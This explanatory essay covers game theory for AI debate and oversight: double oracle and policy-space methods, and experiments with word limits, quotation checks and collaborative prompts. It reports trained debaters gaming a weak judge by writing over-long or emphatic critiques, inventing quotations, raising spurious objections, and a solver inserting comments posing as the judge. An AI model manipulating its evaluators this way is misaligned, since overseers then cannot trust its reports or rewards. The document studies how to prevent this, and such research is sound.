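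Suppose the pot holds 1, and the first player is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. The second player doesn't know which, and can call a bet or fold. If the only possible bet is 1, the second player should call half the time. The first player should always bet with a winning hand and bluff half the time with a losing one. The first player then receives 0.75 on average.

Now suppose the first player bets 10. A program whose calculations included only bets of 1 might treat this as a bet of 1, the nearest it has, and call half the time. With a winning hand, the first player would get 1 if the program folds and 11 if it calls, or 6 on average. By never betting with a losing hand, the first player would earn 3 overall. A program that had included bets of 10 in its calculations would call only one time in eleven and hold the first player to about 0.95.

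One remedy is to add the omitted actions that opponents exploit. Libratus, a program that beat four professional players in 2017, worked out responses overnight to omitted bet sizes that its opponents had used. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, does this systematically for two-player zero-sum games. It starts with a few actions for each player and finds an equilibrium of that small game. It then finds each player's best reply among all the actions in the full game, adds any that earn more, and repeats. In the evidence game, starting from A and a, the method might proceed as follows.

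| Round | Agent 1's messages | Agent 2's messages | Agent 1's payoff in equilibrium | Message to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | a | 2 | b |
| 2 | A | a, b | 0 | B |
| 3 | A, B | a, b | 1 | X |
| 4 | A, B, X | a, b | 2 | none |

In round 3, X would raise agent 1's payoff from 1 to 2, so the δ for a ban on X is 1. When neither player has anything to add, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game. A designer could start with the permitted messages and see which forbidden ones the method adds back.

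The method finds one equilibrium and can miss others. If both players in the review game start with V, it stops immediately at the useless equilibrium, because the best reply to V is V. If both start with T, it stops at honest reporting, so a designer who runs it only from honest play learns nothing about the equilibria the restriction should remove.

Nobody can search every possible argument for the best reply, so policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, use reinforcement learning instead. Each round trains a new policy against a mixture of the opponent's existing policies, then plays it against all of them to fill in a table of payoffs. For debate, each policy would be a trained language model. With ten policies on each side and 1,000 debates for each pair, the table alone would require 100,000 judged debates. The method may also stop too early, because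 training can miss a profitable reply that exists.

### Word limits in trained debates

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides the most direct evidence about a message rule in trained language models. In its main experiment, one model learns to play both Alice, who solves mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticises her solutions. A weaker AI judge, which does not learn during training, then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. Bob's limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he loses reward in proportion to any excess.

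In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long critiques. With the limits, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than when it saw only Alice's solutions. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained without Bob and 77.3% when she was rewarded directly for correct answers. Her accuracy also held after its peak when she trained with Bob, but fell when she trained without him.

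The word limit appears to be a blocking restriction. A tight restriction cannot change who wins a zero-sum game, but Bob won almost every time once the limit was removed. This suggests that the limit helps by stopping Bob from doing something profitable, though it is not proof, because the training runs may not have reached an equilibrium. The limit is easy to enforce because software can count words, but it also prevents Bob from fully explaining subtle errors.

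Bob still found ways to mislead within the limit. He objected to harmless ambiguities in the problems, and when allowed 150 words, he also used bold text and emphatic language. When the experimenters weakened the judge, he regularly invented quotations from Alice's solutions.

Another rule about form worked less well. In training without Bob, the experimenters asked Alice to divide her solutions into short numbered steps, which should have made them easier to check, but her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Without this rule or a critic, she learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all her solutions contained them. A designer may not need to ban such comments, because they were absent from Alice's late-stage solutions when she trained against Bob. Critics that did not learn alongside her gave no such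 benefit, at least in accuracy.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters in 2026. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is still an open challenge.

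### Quotations, questions and instructions

Software could catch invented quotations by comparing them with the original text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used verified quotations in debates about passages that the judge could not read. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped in that setting, but the advantage weakened when the judge could see the passage, so part of the benefit may have come from giving the judge evidence rather than from exposing errors. A quotation check also doesn't stop debaters from choosing accurate but misleading quotations.

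Chen and colleagues removed such a check from their debates about errors in other models' answers. The score for fact verification fell from 89.0 to 88.3 out of 100, but the score for judging whether questions were answerable rose from 79.7 to 80.5. Overall, removing the check made almost no difference, and repeated runs of the same protocol varied by about 1.5 points, so these changes may be chance. The debaters also had instructions to work together toward the truth, which gave them less reason to invent quotations.

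Those instructions seemed to matter far more than the check. Over ten runs with each of four pairs of models, collaborative debates scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive ones. Competitive debate also improved when the models debated only if their initial answers differed, but it still did worse than collaborative debate for every pair.

These models were following prompts, and training can override a prompt. In the experiment with word limits, one version of Bob had instructions to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. After training, this version behaved just like one instructed to argue against Alice. An instruction leaves every message available and every reward unchanged, so it is not a restriction in Milgrom's sense.

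Rules about who may speak can also affect how much an AI gains by being honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compares the score an AI earns by arguing for a true answer with the score it earns by arguing for a false one, using 100 simple mathematics problems and a single judge model. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Letting the judge question a single AI gave honesty a smaller advantage than having the judge read one argument from the AI, or even ignore it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But the models lied only when asked to, so the experiment doesn't show how well the best lie would do.

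*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing rebuttals from debates between prompted models had no measurable effect on the judge's performance. This may not hold in training, where a debater may learn to expect a rebuttal and avoid false claims as a result. In the training experiment with a weakened judge, adding a rebuttal did help.

Prover-verifier training needs no explicit ban on unclear solutions because the verifier's judgment discourages them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes work from 2024 in which Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. However, they also rewarded correct solutions, which they identified using known answers. An overseer has no such answers for questions that people cannot verify.

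### Why good results don't show that an equilibrium is gone

None of these experiments measures whether a rule removed an equilibrium. The word-limit experiment comes closest, because it compared versions of Alice and Bob from nearby points in training. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. But opponents from the same training run have much the same habits, so the comparison doesn't show how much a newly trained opponent could gain, with or without the word limit.

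Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who each keep adapting to the other's latest move will cycle forever. When one model is trained in both roles, learning one role can interfere with the other. The judge's errors can also hinder training. In a separate test, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but made only slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

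Even when training reaches an equilibrium, the starting point can determine which one. If reviewers in the review game send only T and V, a reviewer earns more from T than from V when the other reviewer sends T more than 20% of the time. Reviewers who start above that level will tend toward honest reports, and those who start below it toward vague ones. An experimenter who started with mostly honest models would see honest reports at the end whether or not V was banned.

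A better test would start from the bad equilibrium. The experimenter would train two reviewers without the rule until both always sent V, and check that neither could gain by changing alone. The experimenter would then continue training one copy of the pair under the ban and another without it. If only the pair under the ban became honest, that would be good evidence that the ban had worked. If that pair didn't become honest, the ban might still have removed the equilibrium, because reviewers who had stopped sending T would have to rediscover T and might keep blaming working lines until they did.
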